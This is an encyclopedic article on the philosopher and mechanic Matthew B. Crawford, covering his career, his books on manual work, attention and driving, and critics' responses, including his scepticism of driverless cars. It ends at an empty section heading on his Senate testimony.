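# Matthew B. Crawford: his career, his books and his criticism of technology and AI

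## Career: from political philosophy to a repair shop and back to writing

Matthew B. Crawford (born 1965) is an American political philosopher, essayist and motorcycle mechanic. His best-known book, *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009), is a bestselling defence of skilled manual work, and he has since written on attention, driving and artificial intelligence. Throughout his work, he worries that many modern workplaces and devices leave people with too little agency, the capacity to act on the world by their own judgment and see the effect of what they do.

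That worry is the main reason people cite him on technology. Berkowitz (2023), in *Self-Government*, a post for the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College, likened him to Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers who argued that modern society promises freedom while binding people into systems that make it impossible. Leithart (2026), in *Ownership After AI*, discussed Crawford's question of who will own the "means of thinking", his phrase for the AI systems that people may come to depend on to think. Crawford has also testified before the US Senate and belongs to a council on AI ethics.

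Unlike most critics of technology, Crawford has earned a living as an electrician, a writer of abstracts, the head of a think tank and a mechanic. He uses these jobs as evidence, so the strength of his argument depends partly on the facts of his career.

### Early work and education

Crawford grew up in Berkeley, California, and lived in a commune from age nine to 15. Mertens writes in *The philosopher-mechanic*, a profile for the University of Chicago's magazine, that Crawford worked there instead of going to school and often assisted an electrician because he was small. At 15 he cleaned parts in a Porsche repair shop. He then supported himself through a physics degree at the University of California, Santa Barbara, by doing electrical wiring in the summers.

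The degree did not get him a job, so Crawford went into business illegally as an electrician. His fliers read "Unlicensed but careful", he recalled in *America's Next Motorcycle Philosopher?*, a March 2024 interview with Racket News. His interests had already shifted by then. In his last year at Santa Barbara he had read *The Closing of the American Mind*, an attack on American higher education by the Chicago philosopher Allan Bloom. "It blew me away," he said later, and he went to Chicago to study philosophy, taking a master's degree there in 1992.

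Crawford later used his next job as one of his two main examples against office work. Unable to find much else, he joined a company in the San Francisco Bay Area that sold summaries of academic articles to libraries on CD-ROM. The salary was $23,000, less than he had made as an electrician. He described the job in *The Case for Working with Your Hands* (2009), an essay for the *New York Times Magazine*. His quota started at 15 articles a day and had reached 28 by his eleventh month. Some articles came from *Classical Philology* and contained a lot of Greek, and others came from genetics journals. The trainer taught a method for writing abstracts that supposedly didn't require understanding the text. His supervisor sometimes corrected his grammar but never told him that an abstract had misrepresented its article, because nobody had to read the article to check.

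This was nominally knowledge work, meaning office work that produces information or decisions and that people usually contrast with manual work. Crawford complained that he had to suppress his own thinking to do it, because the more he thought about an article, the more clearly he saw what he had not understood, and that slowed him down.

He returned to Chicago and finished a doctorate in political philosophy in 2000. His dissertation was on politics and eros (roughly, desire or love) in the Greek world and centred on Plutarch, the ancient biographer and moralist. He then held a one-year postdoctoral fellowship at the Committee on Social Thought, where the university brings together work in philosophy, literature and history. His office was between those of the classicist David Grene and the novelist J. M. Coetzee. He was supposed to look for an academic job and turn the dissertation into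 a book.

He did little of either. The academic job market was bleak, and Crawford spent the winter in the basement of his apartment building, taking apart and rebuilding a 1975 Honda motorcycle. Its starter motor passed every test he knew but still did not work. Honda dealers could not explain why, but one service manager sent him to Fred Cousins, who ran an independent repair shop in a Chicago warehouse.

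Cousins began with the checks Crawford had already made. He measured the electrical resistance of the windings, which ruled out a short circuit or a broken wire, and spun the shaft, which turned freely. He then connected a battery, and the motor barely moved. He took the shaft between three fingers and tried to rock it from side to side. It had too much play, perhaps a couple of hundredths of an inch. The bushing, a metal sleeve that holds the end of the shaft in place, had worn down, so the rotor shifted and jammed against the housing when current flowed. Cousins pulled a better bushing from another Honda motor and tapped it in, and the starter worked. After the repair, he lectured on the metallurgy of mid-1970s Honda bushings, and Crawford described him as a scholar.

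He spent much of the next six months in Cousins's shop and went to the university only occasionally. Besides learning technique, he saw what it was like to work as an independent tradesman who knows what he is doing and answers for the result. Front Porch Republic, a localist website, later gave thanks for the poor job market for political theorists, arguing that a professorship would have deprived Crawford of the time and experiences behind his first book.

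### Five months at the Marshall Institute

In the spring of 2001 Crawford found a well-paid job in Washington, and in September he became executive director of the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank concerned with science and public policy. He left after five months.

The reason he gives in the 2009 essay is that the job sometimes required him to reason backward, "from desired conclusion to suitable premise", and that he was making arguments he did not fully believe. He also blamed a boss, recently arrived from the corporate world, who wanted him to project rationality without doing much reasoning. In *Shop Class as Soulcraft* he wrote that part of his work was to make arguments about global warming that happened to coincide with the positions of the oil companies that funded the institute. Mertens also writes that Crawford had to prepare reports sceptical of climate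 change.

The magazine essay did not name the institute. Jonathan Chait identified it in The New Republic's *Motorpsycho Nitemare*, which gave two descriptions of it. The institute promised "balanced and accurate assessments" of science-based policy issues. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, listed it among 43 organisations through which ExxonMobil had spread doubt about climate science, and said the company had paid it $630,000. The group's report covered ExxonMobil's funding from 1998 to 2005, so the figure supports Crawford's general picture but does not show how much oil money the institute received while he was there. No public reply from the institute to Crawford is known, and his account of those months is uncorroborated.

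Chait believed Crawford's account but saw a flaw in his argument. He pointed out that most office work is not as corrupting as work for an industry front group, and that Crawford might have tried the Brookings Institution, a mainstream think tank, before giving up on white-collar jobs. The objection is fair, because a think tank with fixed conclusions is weak evidence about offices in general. The abstracting job supports Crawford better, since nobody there had a political line to defend and the pressure came only from a quota and a measure of output that ignored content. But these are two bad jobs in one man's life, and to generalize from them he has to rely on other people's research, such as the sociologist Robert Jackall's interviews with corporate managers.

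### Shockoe Moto and the university

Crawford had saved enough at the institute to buy tools, and in 2002 he opened Shockoe Moto, an independent motorcycle repair shop in Richmond, Virginia, where he worked mostly on older Japanese and European machines. By his own figures for 2009, he charged $40 an hour because he worked slowly, while some shops charged $70. Only about half his hours were billable, so he earned about $20 for each hour he worked. He had no employees and relied on word of mouth instead of advertising, and he sometimes bartered with machinists and metalworkers. He wrote when business was slow.

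Crawford's writing brought him back to a university. By 2006 he was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Virginia's Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture, according to his byline on the essay *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2006) in *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology and society. Many readers wrote to him, including some who had left prestigious jobs for the trades, and publishers and agents urged him to expand the essay into a book. The fellowship gave him the time to do so, as he told the University of Virginia (2009) shortly before the book was published. *Thinking Outside the Toolbox* (2025), a later profile in The Attic, says the university offered him a fellowship only after the book made him famous, but the 2006 byline rules this out.

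The book reached the top 15 of the *New York Times* bestseller list, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama praised it in the paper's book review. Crawford also appeared on the satirical television show *The Colbert Report*. He remarked in The Rumpus' *Work Befitting A Free Man* (2009) that the people now treating him as a voice in the culture would have asked him two years earlier, "What are you doing with your life?"

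He has published three books:

- In *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009) he argues that skilled manual work demands more thought, and offers more agency, than much of the office work that enjoys higher prestige.
- In *The World Beyond Your Head* (2015) he turns to attention, and to how people become individuals through skilled dealings with things and with other people.
- In *Why We Drive* (2020) he defends driving as an exercise of skill and judgment against the push to automate it.

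Biographical notes differ on his title at the university. Claremont McKenna College's *William F. Podlich Distinguished Fellows* listed him as a research fellow in autumn 2010, and Comment's *Matthew Crawford*, a contributor's note from before April 2015, listed him as a senior fellow. A Social Trends Institute note from 2020 or later has "research fellow", while Mars Hill Audio's *Matthew B. Crawford*, which is undated but mentions his newsletter, has "Senior Fellow". Senior fellow is more likely to be his current title, but the latest note that can be dated with any precision is more than ten years old.

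It is unclear whether Shockoe Moto still repairs motorcycles. The latest direct evidence is the same Social Trends Institute note, which calls Crawford the shop's proprietor. Berkowitz wrote in 2023 that Crawford "has also been a motorcycle repairman", which may suggest that he had stopped but does not prove it. In the 2024 interview, Crawford spoke of opening the shop and did not mention closing it.

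### Archedelia

By March 2024 Crawford was writing a newsletter, *Archedelia*, on Substack. He told Racket News he had the impression that the large New York publishers had narrowed what they considered saleable or even permissible, though he said he could be wrong. He also wanted to publish faster because events were moving quickly. He thought of the newsletter as "a messier book that unfolds in real time", for readers who had chosen it rather than a public whose tastes a publisher had to guess.

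In an early essay, Crawford complains about automatic bathroom taps, which he thinks are designed as if everyone were too irresponsible to turn off the water. Another essay is about old cars and the policies that send them to the scrapyard. In 2025 he wrote about AI, private equity, motorsport, the decline of universities and the origins of social order.

Crawford's most sustained project that year was a seminar on vitalism, which ran in instalments until April. He uses the word for a tradition that values energy, spirit and growth, a looser meaning than the old biological doctrine it often refers to, that living things contain a special force. In the sixth session, *American weirdos*, Crawford (2025) gave the tradition two opponents. The political one is "the asphyxiation of life by managerialism", by which he means the ever closer supervision of people by personnel departments and by companies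 that track them online. The metaphysical one is the view that a human being is only a mechanism. He connects the two through AI. If people are only synapses and neurotransmitters, he reasons, then replacing them with software merely swaps carbon for silicon, and an industry that does so is acting consistently.

Other sessions dealt with the German philosopher Max Scheler on resentment and with the question of whether Christianity can be noble. For the last session, Crawford (2025) turned in *Archedelia* to Joseph Ratzinger, the theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI, for a way out of "soft despotism". The term comes from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy, and describes a mild, protective power that keeps citizens passive by managing their lives for them. Crawford warned that vitalism slides easily into militarism and imperial adventure, and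 that "unbridled capitalism" can take it over, with the novelist Ayn Rand as his example.

### Political position

Mertens described *Shop Class as Soulcraft* as "conservative in outlook and aristocratic in spirit", and that still describes much of Crawford's writing. He admires self-reliance and human excellence and distrusts progressive moralising. He writes for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal, but also for *Le Monde*. Some of his newsletter titles are polemical. A 2025 piece on Portland, for example, is subtitled "Self-infantilization of the gentry as prelude to revolution".

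He disagrees with much of the American right on economics. He objects to large concentrations of capital and to managers whose pay depends on short-term profits for distant shareholders. He wrote in the book that defenders of free markets forget that "what we really want is free men". In the 2009 essay he called big business and big government "idols of the right and the left" and doubted that either could reliably provide good work. He wanted an economy with more owners and fewer managers.

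His remarks on the environment show why Racket News found him hard to categorize. He left a think tank over its climate arguments, but he now mocks "Green piety" and accuses the renewable energy sector of lobbying for subsidies before it had an industry to support. He describes schemes for scrapping old cars as a public-relations project that oil companies began in the 1990s. In each case he suspects an industry of presenting its own interests as science or virtue.

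The seminar on vitalism also touched on current politics. In February 2025 Crawford wrote that "animal spirits" had returned to public life with Donald Trump and Elon Musk, and that understanding their appeal would explain something lasting about American life. He offered this as a diagnosis, a paragraph after his warning about militarism and unbridled capitalism.

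## Manual skill and attention: the arguments of the first two books

Crawford began the 2006 essay that grew into *Shop Class as Soulcraft* by describing a warehouse in Richmond full of used lathes, milling machines and table saws. Most came from schools, which were closing their workshops to prepare pupils for knowledge work. Crawford thought the schools had misjudged both kinds of work. He argued that skilled manual work requires thought, that the worker cannot talk his way out of a bad result, and that this constant correction improves his character. He thought much office work has none of these advantages, because managers have organized it so that employees do not need to think.

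### Thinking in the repair shop

In the 2009 magazine essay, Crawford complained that people often assume a job is stupid because it is dirty, and he answered by describing how a mechanic diagnoses a fault. The mechanic imagines several chains of cause and effect that could produce the symptom, and judges how likely each is before he takes anything apart. He needs to know how different makers designed their engines and how each design tends to fail. He also needs a memory for sounds, since worn pistons can sound much like loose valve tappets. If the motorcycle is 30 years old and its maker has gone out of business, only other mechanics have most of this knowledge, so he has to telephone them.

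The mechanic must also consider the work and risk involved in checking each possible cause. Suppose a 1970s Honda won't start and the fault may lie in the starter clutch. The clutch sits behind a cover with eight Phillips-head screws, which are almost always rounded out and corroded. He might have to drill out all eight, and he could damage the engine case. It may therefore make sense to test a less likely cause first. Factory manuals prescribe eliminating possible causes systematically, but they don't account for difficulties such as corroded screws.

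Crawford's example doesn't quite prove his conclusion that no set of rules could anticipate the right response. A manual could include a rule for weighing the likelihood of each cause against the effort and risk of checking it. The mechanic would still have to judge how badly these particular screws have corroded and how much risk to take with someone else's engine.

The 2006 version was more careful. Crawford discussed a program by the cognitive scientists Mike Eisenberg and Ann Nishioka Eisenberg that unfolded solid shapes into flat paper patterns. For one eight-sided pyramid, it produced a pattern that was mathematically correct but very hard to assemble, because eight tall triangles had to meet at one point. Crawford inferred that any such program would need constraints that people learn only by folding paper. He left it to cognitive scientists to determine whether this limits the automation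 of work.

### Stochastic arts and the judgment of reality

Crawford borrows Aristotle's term "stochastic art" for skills such as medicine and repair, in which a person can do good work and still fail because he did not make the thing he is treating. For example, Fred Cousins, who repaired Crawford's starter motor in Chicago, had not designed the motor or chosen the metal of its bushing. He diagnosed the fault correctly, but the motor might still not have worked if he had not found a better bushing.

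Sometimes the mechanic adds to the trouble. Crawford once dropped a feeler gauge, a thin metal strip for measuring gaps, into the crankcase of an almost new Kawasaki during a routine valve adjustment. He got it out with a stethoscope and a helper, which saved him from taking the whole engine apart. As Russell Arben Fox noted in a review at Front Porch Republic, Crawford thinks the constant risk of failure teaches attentiveness, a virtue he finds less glamorous than creativity.

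The uncertainty of repair complicates Crawford's next claim, that nobody can argue with the results of manual work. Crawford wrote in 2006 that a tradesman has no need to explain how good he is, because he can point to the building that stands or the lights that come on. He faces "the infallible judgment of reality". This is convincing for a light switch, but in a stochastic art like repair, a good mechanic may fail through bad luck, and a poor one can blame bad luck for his mistake.

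Crawford met this difficulty whenever he had to write a bill, as he described in "Work and Self-Knowledge", his part of the forum *The Value of Manual Work* (Chirinos, Crawford and d'Avenia, 2012). If he had caused a new problem while fixing an old one, he had to decide whether it was chance or something he should have foreseen, and whether to charge for the extra hours. A running engine proves that the repair worked, but not whose fault the delay was or what the work was worth. He found himself composing "little justificatory narratives" and putting off naming the price. He also admitted that knowing more than the customer tempted him to be dishonest.

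He answered that other practitioners can judge the work. The customer sees only that the motorcycle runs, while another mechanic can recognize how well the work was done. This saves the claim but also changes it, because the standard now depends on physical things and on a community of competent people, which many professions have.

In his review at Front Porch Republic, Samuel Goldman similarly argued that physicians, lawyers, programmers and accountants all answer to objective standards, even if those standards are not wholly tangible. He thought Crawford's real quarrel was with "pseudo-knowledge work" such as writing abstracts. In the 2012 forum, Chirinos likewise treated academic research as a craft, an idea she took from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. The objection succeeds against any broad contrast between manual and mental work, and Crawford can hardly reject it, since he himself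 compares the mechanic to a doctor.

### Does repair improve character?

First Things' *In Praise of the Repairman* highlights the book's passage on a broken washing machine. The machine exists to serve its owner, but an owner who wants to fix it has to ask what it needs. Crawford contrasts this attitude with that of the narcissist, who treats everything as an extension of his own will. A mechanic learns to doubt his first guess, and Crawford regards that as a moral habit as well as an intellectual one. In 2006 he suggested that craftsmen might be better at resisting demagogues and advertisers, because they are used to telling the right way to do something from the wrong way.

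He has little evidence for this beyond his own experience. He does not compare mechanics with office workers as groups, and careful people may just last longer in the trade. Crawford partly concedes this in the 2009 essay when he says the virtue develops in a mechanic "if he is the sort who goes on to become good at it". Close attention to an engine also evidently does not make a mechanic considerate towards his coworkers. Crawford concedes in the book, in a passage that Fox quotes, that workers in the trades probably abuse one another more than office workers do, and that newcomers, women and nonwhite workers are especially likely to suffer.

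### The separation of thinking from doing

Crawford's case against office work starts with the factory. Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management, wanted managers to collect what workmen knew about their trades, reduce it to rules, and move "all possible brain work" from the shop floor to a planning department. Crawford calls this the separation of thinking from doing, in which workers only carry out what planners or machines decide. He follows the Marxist writer Harry Braverman in arguing that the main aim was cheaper labour. Once a job requires no judgment, an employer can replace a skilled worker with an unskilled one at lower pay. Firms that keep their craftsmen then have higher costs and must copy the method, and the craft dies out.

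Crawford cites Henry Ford's assembly line of 1913 as evidence. Car makers had recruited craftsmen from bicycle and carriage shops, and so many workers quit the new line that by the end of the year the company had to hire 963 people to add 100 to its workforce. Crawford attributes this to the natural revulsion of men who had known better work. Ford then doubled the daily wage, which made workers anxious to keep their jobs and let him speed up the line until it produced cars two and then three times as fast.

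The figures suggest that workers hated the line at the old wage, but that enough of them would tolerate it for twice the money. Crawford attributes their tolerance partly to habit and the disappearance of alternatives, and partly to consumer debt, which kept people in dull jobs so they could make their payments. He does not weigh what buyers gained from cheaper cars against what the workers lost.

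In his account of office work, Crawford relied on Barbara Garson's *The Electronic Sweatshop*, a book about how companies computerized professional work. A "knowledge engineer" would interview an expert for weeks or months, watch the expert work on sample problems, and turn the expert's decisions into hundreds or thousands of rules of thumb for a computer. Less qualified staff could then pass on the computer's advice. Crawford predicted "a rising sea of clerkdom" in which only a shrinking elite would do real thinking.

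Crawford had experienced such work himself in the abstract-writing job, with its rising quota. He recalled that the pace demanded complete concentration but also made it impossible, and that he was always sleepy. He thought the moral effect was worse, because he had to stop caring whether he had done justice to an author or misled a library user. A colleague named Mike used to describe over lunch the outrageous things he had put in his abstracts, and confided that he was using heroin at work.

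Crawford used Robert Jackall's interviews to describe a different problem among managers higher up. Their superiors could reverse any of their decisions, so the managers learned not to commit to one too firmly.

Cheap labour only partly explains how the abstracting firm operated, since Crawford doubted that its quota maximized profits in the long run. In *Crawford Responds*, a reply to a forum on the book, Crawford (2010) named a second cause, "a fetish of rational administration" that is hostile to judgment based on experience.

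These arguments give good grounds for believing that people are better off in jobs that leave them some judgment and let them see its effect, and that some trades offer this more reliably than many office jobs with higher prestige. This conclusion is narrower than the contrast between workshop and cubicle suggests. Crawford compares an independent mechanic, who chooses his own methods and meets his customers, with a clerk on a quota, but one could as easily compare a surgeon with someone who tightens the same bolt all day. Crawford knows this. He thinks assembly-line work, though manual, degrades people for the same reason his abstracting job did.

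Crawford advised young people to go to college and learn a trade in the summers. His argument does not imply that they should avoid university, or that working with one's hands is better in itself. Francis Fukuyama seems to have read him this way. The *New Atlantis* page for Crawford's book quotes Fukuyama calling it a book "about human excellence and the way it is undervalued in contemporary America".

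### Who can have such work?

The reviewer for Slate objected, "We all can't become motorcycle mechanics." Bachko, in *Hand Crafted*, liked Crawford's vision but wanted more guidance on how to achieve it. Crawford had said in 2006 that he offered no programme.

Crawford's economic argument came from the Princeton economist Alan Blinder, who distinguished between services that can be delivered over a wire and those that require a person on the spot. Employers can send the first kind abroad, but not the second, such as unclogging a toilet. That is a good reason to expect plumbers and mechanics to find work. It does not show that they will own the business or set their own pace, and much of what Crawford values depends on that independence. Goldman also pointed out that Crawford was a physicist's son who had chosen both his trade and his city, and Goldman saw a good deal of "lifestyle" in his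 example.

Crawford blamed the decline of shop class on culture, because he found the idea that manual work would disappear preposterous. The National's *Nice work if you can get it* offered the simpler explanation that schools may have dropped the classes because there were fewer factory jobs for their pupils. If so, the schools' mistake was less snobbery than treating plumbing and factory work as the same thing, which Crawford also accused them of.

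Reviewers also objected to how masculine his ideal is. In the 2006 essay a tradesman "feels like a man, not a cog in a machine". PopMatters' *Real men use their tools* accused him of portraying people who don't work with their hands as "deracinated half men". Fox disliked the book's references to "cheap whores" and "cliques of girls", and its admiration for the dirty jokes of the garage. Crawford had written briefly that most of his characters happened to be men, but that women would equally recognize the appeal of tangible, useful work. Goldman thought this avoided the issue, and asked whether cooking and laundry would count.

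Cooking surely meets Crawford's own criteria, since it takes judgment and a burnt sauce is as hard to explain away as a dead engine. Chirinos used Crawford's argument to defend care and household work, which classical philosophers had associated with women and slaves and considered unfit for the good life. The argument therefore does not depend on masculinity. Fox raised a harder problem. Crawford wants people to learn skills in close-knit groups and admits that such groups are rough on women, but he does not consider what a trade loses when it discourages half its possible apprentices.

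In *Book Review* (2019), drossbucket estimated that around 80 percent of the characters in the second book were male, and could remember only one woman, a musician, who had the qualities Crawford admires.

### Attention as a shared resource

In *The World Beyond Your Head* (2015), Crawford returns to the attentiveness he had admired in mechanics and asks who controls it. *Paying Attention*, in the Washington Examiner, gives the example of an airline passenger who lowers the tray table and finds an advertisement on it. Shoppers who swipe a credit card see advertisements on the screen they have to keep watching in order to pay. Crawford regards this as appropriation, because a company has taken attention that belonged to the shopper and sold it to an advertiser.

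His remedy is an "attentional commons". The blogger mphilliber (2016), in *"The World Beyond Your Head" by Matthew B. Crawford. A Review*, quotes Crawford's description of attention as a "private yet public resource" that people should share justly. Crawford compares it to clean air or water, which everyone needs and a polluter can spoil. He proposes a right not to be addressed, which would apply to companies that reach people by mechanical means but not to a stranger who starts a conversation. He notes that airports already sell quiet to passengers who can afford the business-class lounge, while everyone else sits among the screens.

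The comparison with air works well for places people cannot avoid, but less well for a phone or a casino, because a defender of the industry can reply that nobody has to look or play.

### Freedom, jigs and real things

Crawford thinks this defence rests on a mistaken idea of freedom as choice without hindrance. He traces the idea to Immanuel Kant, who held that objects should have no influence on the will. Barkley (2015), in *The World Beyond Your Head*, explains that Kant was trying to protect free will from scientific determinism by separating the will from the things people deal with. Boston Review's *The World Beyond Your Head* adds the "detached, autonomous self" of rational choice theory as another of Crawford's targets. Crawford worries that people who think of freedom this way take their preferences as simply their own and do not ask who arranged the surroundings in which they formed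 them.

The philosopher and novelist Rebecca Newberger Goldstein was not persuaded by Crawford's history of the Enlightenment. Her review in *The Atlantic* was largely negative, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Rebecca Goldstein explains the Enlightenment* (2015). She wrote that Crawford blames a philosophical tradition, which he calls the Enlightenment, for robbing people of the world outside their minds, and she gave her own account of what the Enlightenment was. Crawford's history is open to criticism because many Enlightenment thinkers were experimenters, and Kant's remark concerns what gives a moral law its authority, not whether people should attend to physical objects. But Crawford's point about preferences does not depend on Kant, and his examples support it better than Kant does.

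In woodworking, a jig is a device that guides a tool or holds the work in place, so that a carpenter can cut several boards to the same length without measuring each one. Crawford extends the word to any arrangement of a workplace that makes a repeated action easier. A short-order cook who lays out ingredients in the order he will need them has less to remember and can attend to the food. Limiting his own options helps him work better. Crawford thinks all skill requires submitting to limits like this. A musician has to submit to the constraints of an instrument for years before she can improvise on it.

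Designers of gambling machines also arrange a person's surroundings, but for the casino's benefit. Commonweal reports that they have replaced levers and spinning reels with buttons and video screens, and that a player can now get through more than a thousand games an hour. Some machines play automatically. The industry calls such design "player-centric". Crawford describes gamblers so absorbed that they urinate in their clothes, and others who get in the way of medics trying to reach a heart-attack victim. Nobody forces them to press the button, but they cannot get better at a slot machine with practice, because nothing they learn affects the next result.

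Crawford contrasts gamblers with the makers of pipe organs, who work in a centuries-old tradition. A builder has to understand how his predecessors solved a problem before he can improve on their solution, and Crawford calls this a "dynamic of reverence and rebellion". In the passage mphilliber quotes, the builder sees his own inventiveness as "a going further in a trajectory he has inherited". Organ builders can be as absorbed as gamblers, and they too accept tight constraints. But they learn from their results, and their constraints come from wood, metal, sound and the judgment of other builders, while the gambler's come from a company that profits when he keeps playing.

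Gulick considered the second book stronger and more provocative than the first, and *The Other Internet* in First Things said it excelled in diagnosis. Bookforum's reviewer was harsher, saying that Crawford was trying to "wring a social theory from a set of personal grievances" and that the French theorist Guy Debord had made many of the same arguments in *The Society of the Spectacle*, which influenced the Paris protests of 1968. The complaint about grievances is fair to Crawford's discussion of airport screens, which mostly annoyed Crawford himself, but less fair to the material on gambling, which draws on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's research among players and machine designers in Las Vegas.

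## Driving, smart devices and rule by algorithm

In *Why We Drive* (2020), Crawford turns to a skill that most American adults use, unlike building pipe organs or repairing old motorcycles. He treats driving as something ordinary people still practise every day, and asks what they would lose if machines took it over. At the end of the book he writes, "To drive is to exercise one's skill at being free" (quoted in the philosopher John Gray's 2020 review).

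### The driver as a faulty part

Crawford's criticism begins with cars that people still drive themselves. He once drove a 400-horsepower Audi RS3, expecting excitement, but could not connect with it. The New Atlantis' *The End of History and the Fast Man* quotes his description of the gear paddles as "mere logic gates". The car seemed to take his commands "as a general statement of mood". In the cars he prefers, the driver feels the road through the controls and can correct a mistake at once, much as a mechanic learns from working on an engine.

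He also worries that warning systems may lead some drivers to listen for alarms instead of paying attention, and he cites a 2016 study published by the Association for Computing Machinery that describes this risk. These drivers come to need the alarms, and the designers' assumption that people are incompetent "becomes progressively self-fulfilling".

*Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google*, a 2015 New York Times report published in the Irish Times, mentions an insurance study that seems to support Crawford. Cars with lane-departure warnings had a slightly higher crash rate than cars without them. But Bill Windsor, a safety expert at the insurer Nationwide, suggested that drivers sometimes got tired of the beeping and switched the system off. If so, the problem was an annoying device, and the drivers had not necessarily lost any skill.

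Crawford thinks automation tends to spread once it has begun, because people and machines "have a hard time sharing control". Designers come to see each remaining use of human judgment as a bug. He expects driverless cars to become mandatory, perhaps because the law requires them, insurers make human driving too expensive, or cities reserve scarce road space for them. Elon Musk predicted in 2015 that lawmakers might ban human drivers as too dangerous.

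Crawford also values driving as a form of cooperation between strangers. In the Literary Hub podcast episode *Matthew B. Crawford on Social Trust and the Rules of the Road*, he gave the example of Rome, where drivers pay little attention to the rules and work things out as they go.

His historical example is the German autobahn. The Nazis abolished speed limits in the 1930s and expected the chivalry and obedience of a "traffic community" to replace them. As Gray recounts, German traffic deaths then rose until they were the worst in Europe, and the limits were back by 1939. Much of the autobahn has no speed limit today, yet Germany has one of the lowest rates of traffic deaths in the world. Crawford infers that trust between drivers has to grow slowly and that no government can decree it. The history shows that the same rule can have very different results, but it doesn't isolate trust as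 the cause, since cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved greatly after the war.

### The Google car at the four-way stop

Crawford's favourite example is a 2009 test drive. A Google car reached a junction where drivers from all four directions must stop and then take turns. Its software waited for the other cars to stop completely, but the human drivers kept inching forward to gain an advantage, so the Google car never moved.

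In *Big Tech and the Challenge of Self-Government*, an essay for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Crawford (2024) adds that the car blocked the intersection until someone towed it away. In his interview with Racket News, he says instead that it needed a reboot. In both versions, the engineer in charge concluded from the episode that human beings need to be "less idiotic".

The 2015 newspaper report supports only part of this. It describes the paralysed car but doesn't mention a tow truck or a reboot. The engineer was Dmitri Dolgov, Google's head of software for the project, and his "less idiotic" remark was about something he had learned from the project as a whole. Crawford linked the remark to the incident, which makes Dolgov look more obtuse than the report does.

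Crawford's main point, which doesn't depend on the remark, is that drivers use social intelligence when it is unclear who should go first. They make eye contact, wave another driver through, or creep forward to show that they mean to go. He says this intelligence was "completely invisible to the Google guy". He takes "less idiotic" to mean more like a computer, and so easier for a machine to read.

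By 2015 Google had programmed its cars to inch forward at four-way stops to signal that they were going next. "Driving is a social game," Dolgov said that December in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). The engineers had therefore accepted Crawford's description of an intersection and concluded that the machine should learn to behave more like people. This undermines his claim that they couldn't see what drivers were doing, but it doesn't address his worry that passengers no longer have to negotiate with anybody.

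He connects that worry with Tocqueville, who thought Americans learned to govern themselves through small practical activities that required them to improvise and cooperate. Crawford argues that if machines take over such activities, people lose the habits of self-government and get used to the mild, protective power of soft despotism. In the book he finds those habits among amateur racers in Nevada. Before a 250-mile desert race they met to go over the rules, and they kept to a strict speed limit in the town of Caliente on the honour system because they wanted to stay on good terms with residents.

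The racers illustrate Tocqueville's idea well, since they belong to an association and look after its reputation. The intersection is a weaker example, because drivers at a four-way stop deal with each other for a few seconds and make no rules together. Crawford offers no evidence that people who drive are better citizens than people who take the train, and passengers on a crowded train have to accommodate strangers too.

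### If the machine drives more safely

Crawford expects his opponents to appeal to safety, and complains that anyone who questions driverless cars risks "being labeled pro-death". He responds partly by arguing that officials and companies often use safety as a cover for other aims. Appleyard (2020), in *The freedom of driving*, retells Crawford's story of John Bills, a Chicago transport official who pocketed up to $2,000 for each new traffic camera and made about $2 million before he went to prison. Crawford also cites studies showing that authorities often put cameras at the most profitable intersections rather than the most dangerous ones. This is a good reason to check what a safety measure achieves, but it isn't evidence of how well a driverless car drives.

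In 2015 researchers at the University of Michigan found that driverless cars crashed at twice the rate of ordinary ones but were never at fault. Usually a human driver had run into them from behind at low speed. Google's cars had been in 17 minor crashes in two million miles of testing. A police officer in Mountain View, California, stopped one for holding up traffic at 24 miles an hour where the limit was 35. These incidents fit Crawford's view that driving depends on unwritten expectations, because the cars caused trouble by obeying the written rules.

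Driverless cars have improved a great deal since then. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has compared tens of millions of driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that its cars had far fewer crashes that injured people. Crawford can still object to systems that leave a bored human partly in charge, but he can't reasonably claim that human skill makes city streets safer than a good machine does.

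Crawford's claim that driving has value in itself still holds, but that value has to be weighed against the risk to other people. He mentions four trips to the emergency room in 12 months, and he may accept that risk for himself on a dirt trail, but a pedestrian crossing the road has not agreed to it. If replacing human drivers would save many lives, the pleasure and dignity of driving don't seem enough to justify keeping human drivers on busy public roads. They are still a good reason to keep racetracks, trails and perhaps quiet roads open to people who want to drive.

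Crawford's strongest argument against driverless cars is about power. The safer the cars are, the more reason governments and insurers have to make them compulsory, and passengers would then depend on whoever runs them. Crawford suspects that technology companies want driverless cars because commuters who don't have to watch the road can look at advertisements. He imagines a car that takes its passenger past a shop that is running a promotion. He is speculating about motive, and Google had a more obvious one, since it was already planning to sell rides by 2015. But a company that charges fares could also sell its passengers' attention to advertisers.

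Crawford also says nobody asked for driverless cars. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he cited Pew polls in which most people were wary of them. He complained too that one of the commissioners who let large numbers of them onto San Francisco's streets had been general counsel of Cruise, a driverless-car company. The complaint about the commissioner is more serious, because people who distrust a new product may change their minds after trying it, while residents can't opt out of a regulator's decision about their streets.

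### Reviews of *Why We Drive*

Most reviewers liked *Why We Drive*. Gray called it "one of the most original and mind-opening studies of practical philosophy" in many years. Penguin's page for the book quotes Tim Adams of the Observer, who describes it as "a vivid and heartfelt manifesto" against the loss of agency. In a longer extract on Book Marks, Adams adds that people have already handed much of their ability to find their way to "black-box algorithms".

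Appleyard found the book absorbing but strange. He wrote that almost all its ideas come in the first 50 pages, and that most of the rest is about rebuilding a Volkswagen Beetle, demolition derbies, desert racing and road rage. Gray objected that these pursuits are somewhat remote from the life of a commuter who has to drive. Someone stuck in traffic every morning might gladly give up this freedom for an hour's sleep.

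The book's main omission was the environment. Iancu Daramus (2021), who reviewed it for the London School of Economics, pointed out that SUVs were the second-largest cause of the growth in carbon emissions over the preceding decade, and trucks the fourth-largest. He found it dispiriting that a writer who argues so well for looking after objects said so little about looking after the natural world. Crawford's defence of old cars answers this only in part, because keeping an old car on the road avoids the emissions from building a new one, but the car still burns petrol.

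### The Senate testimony

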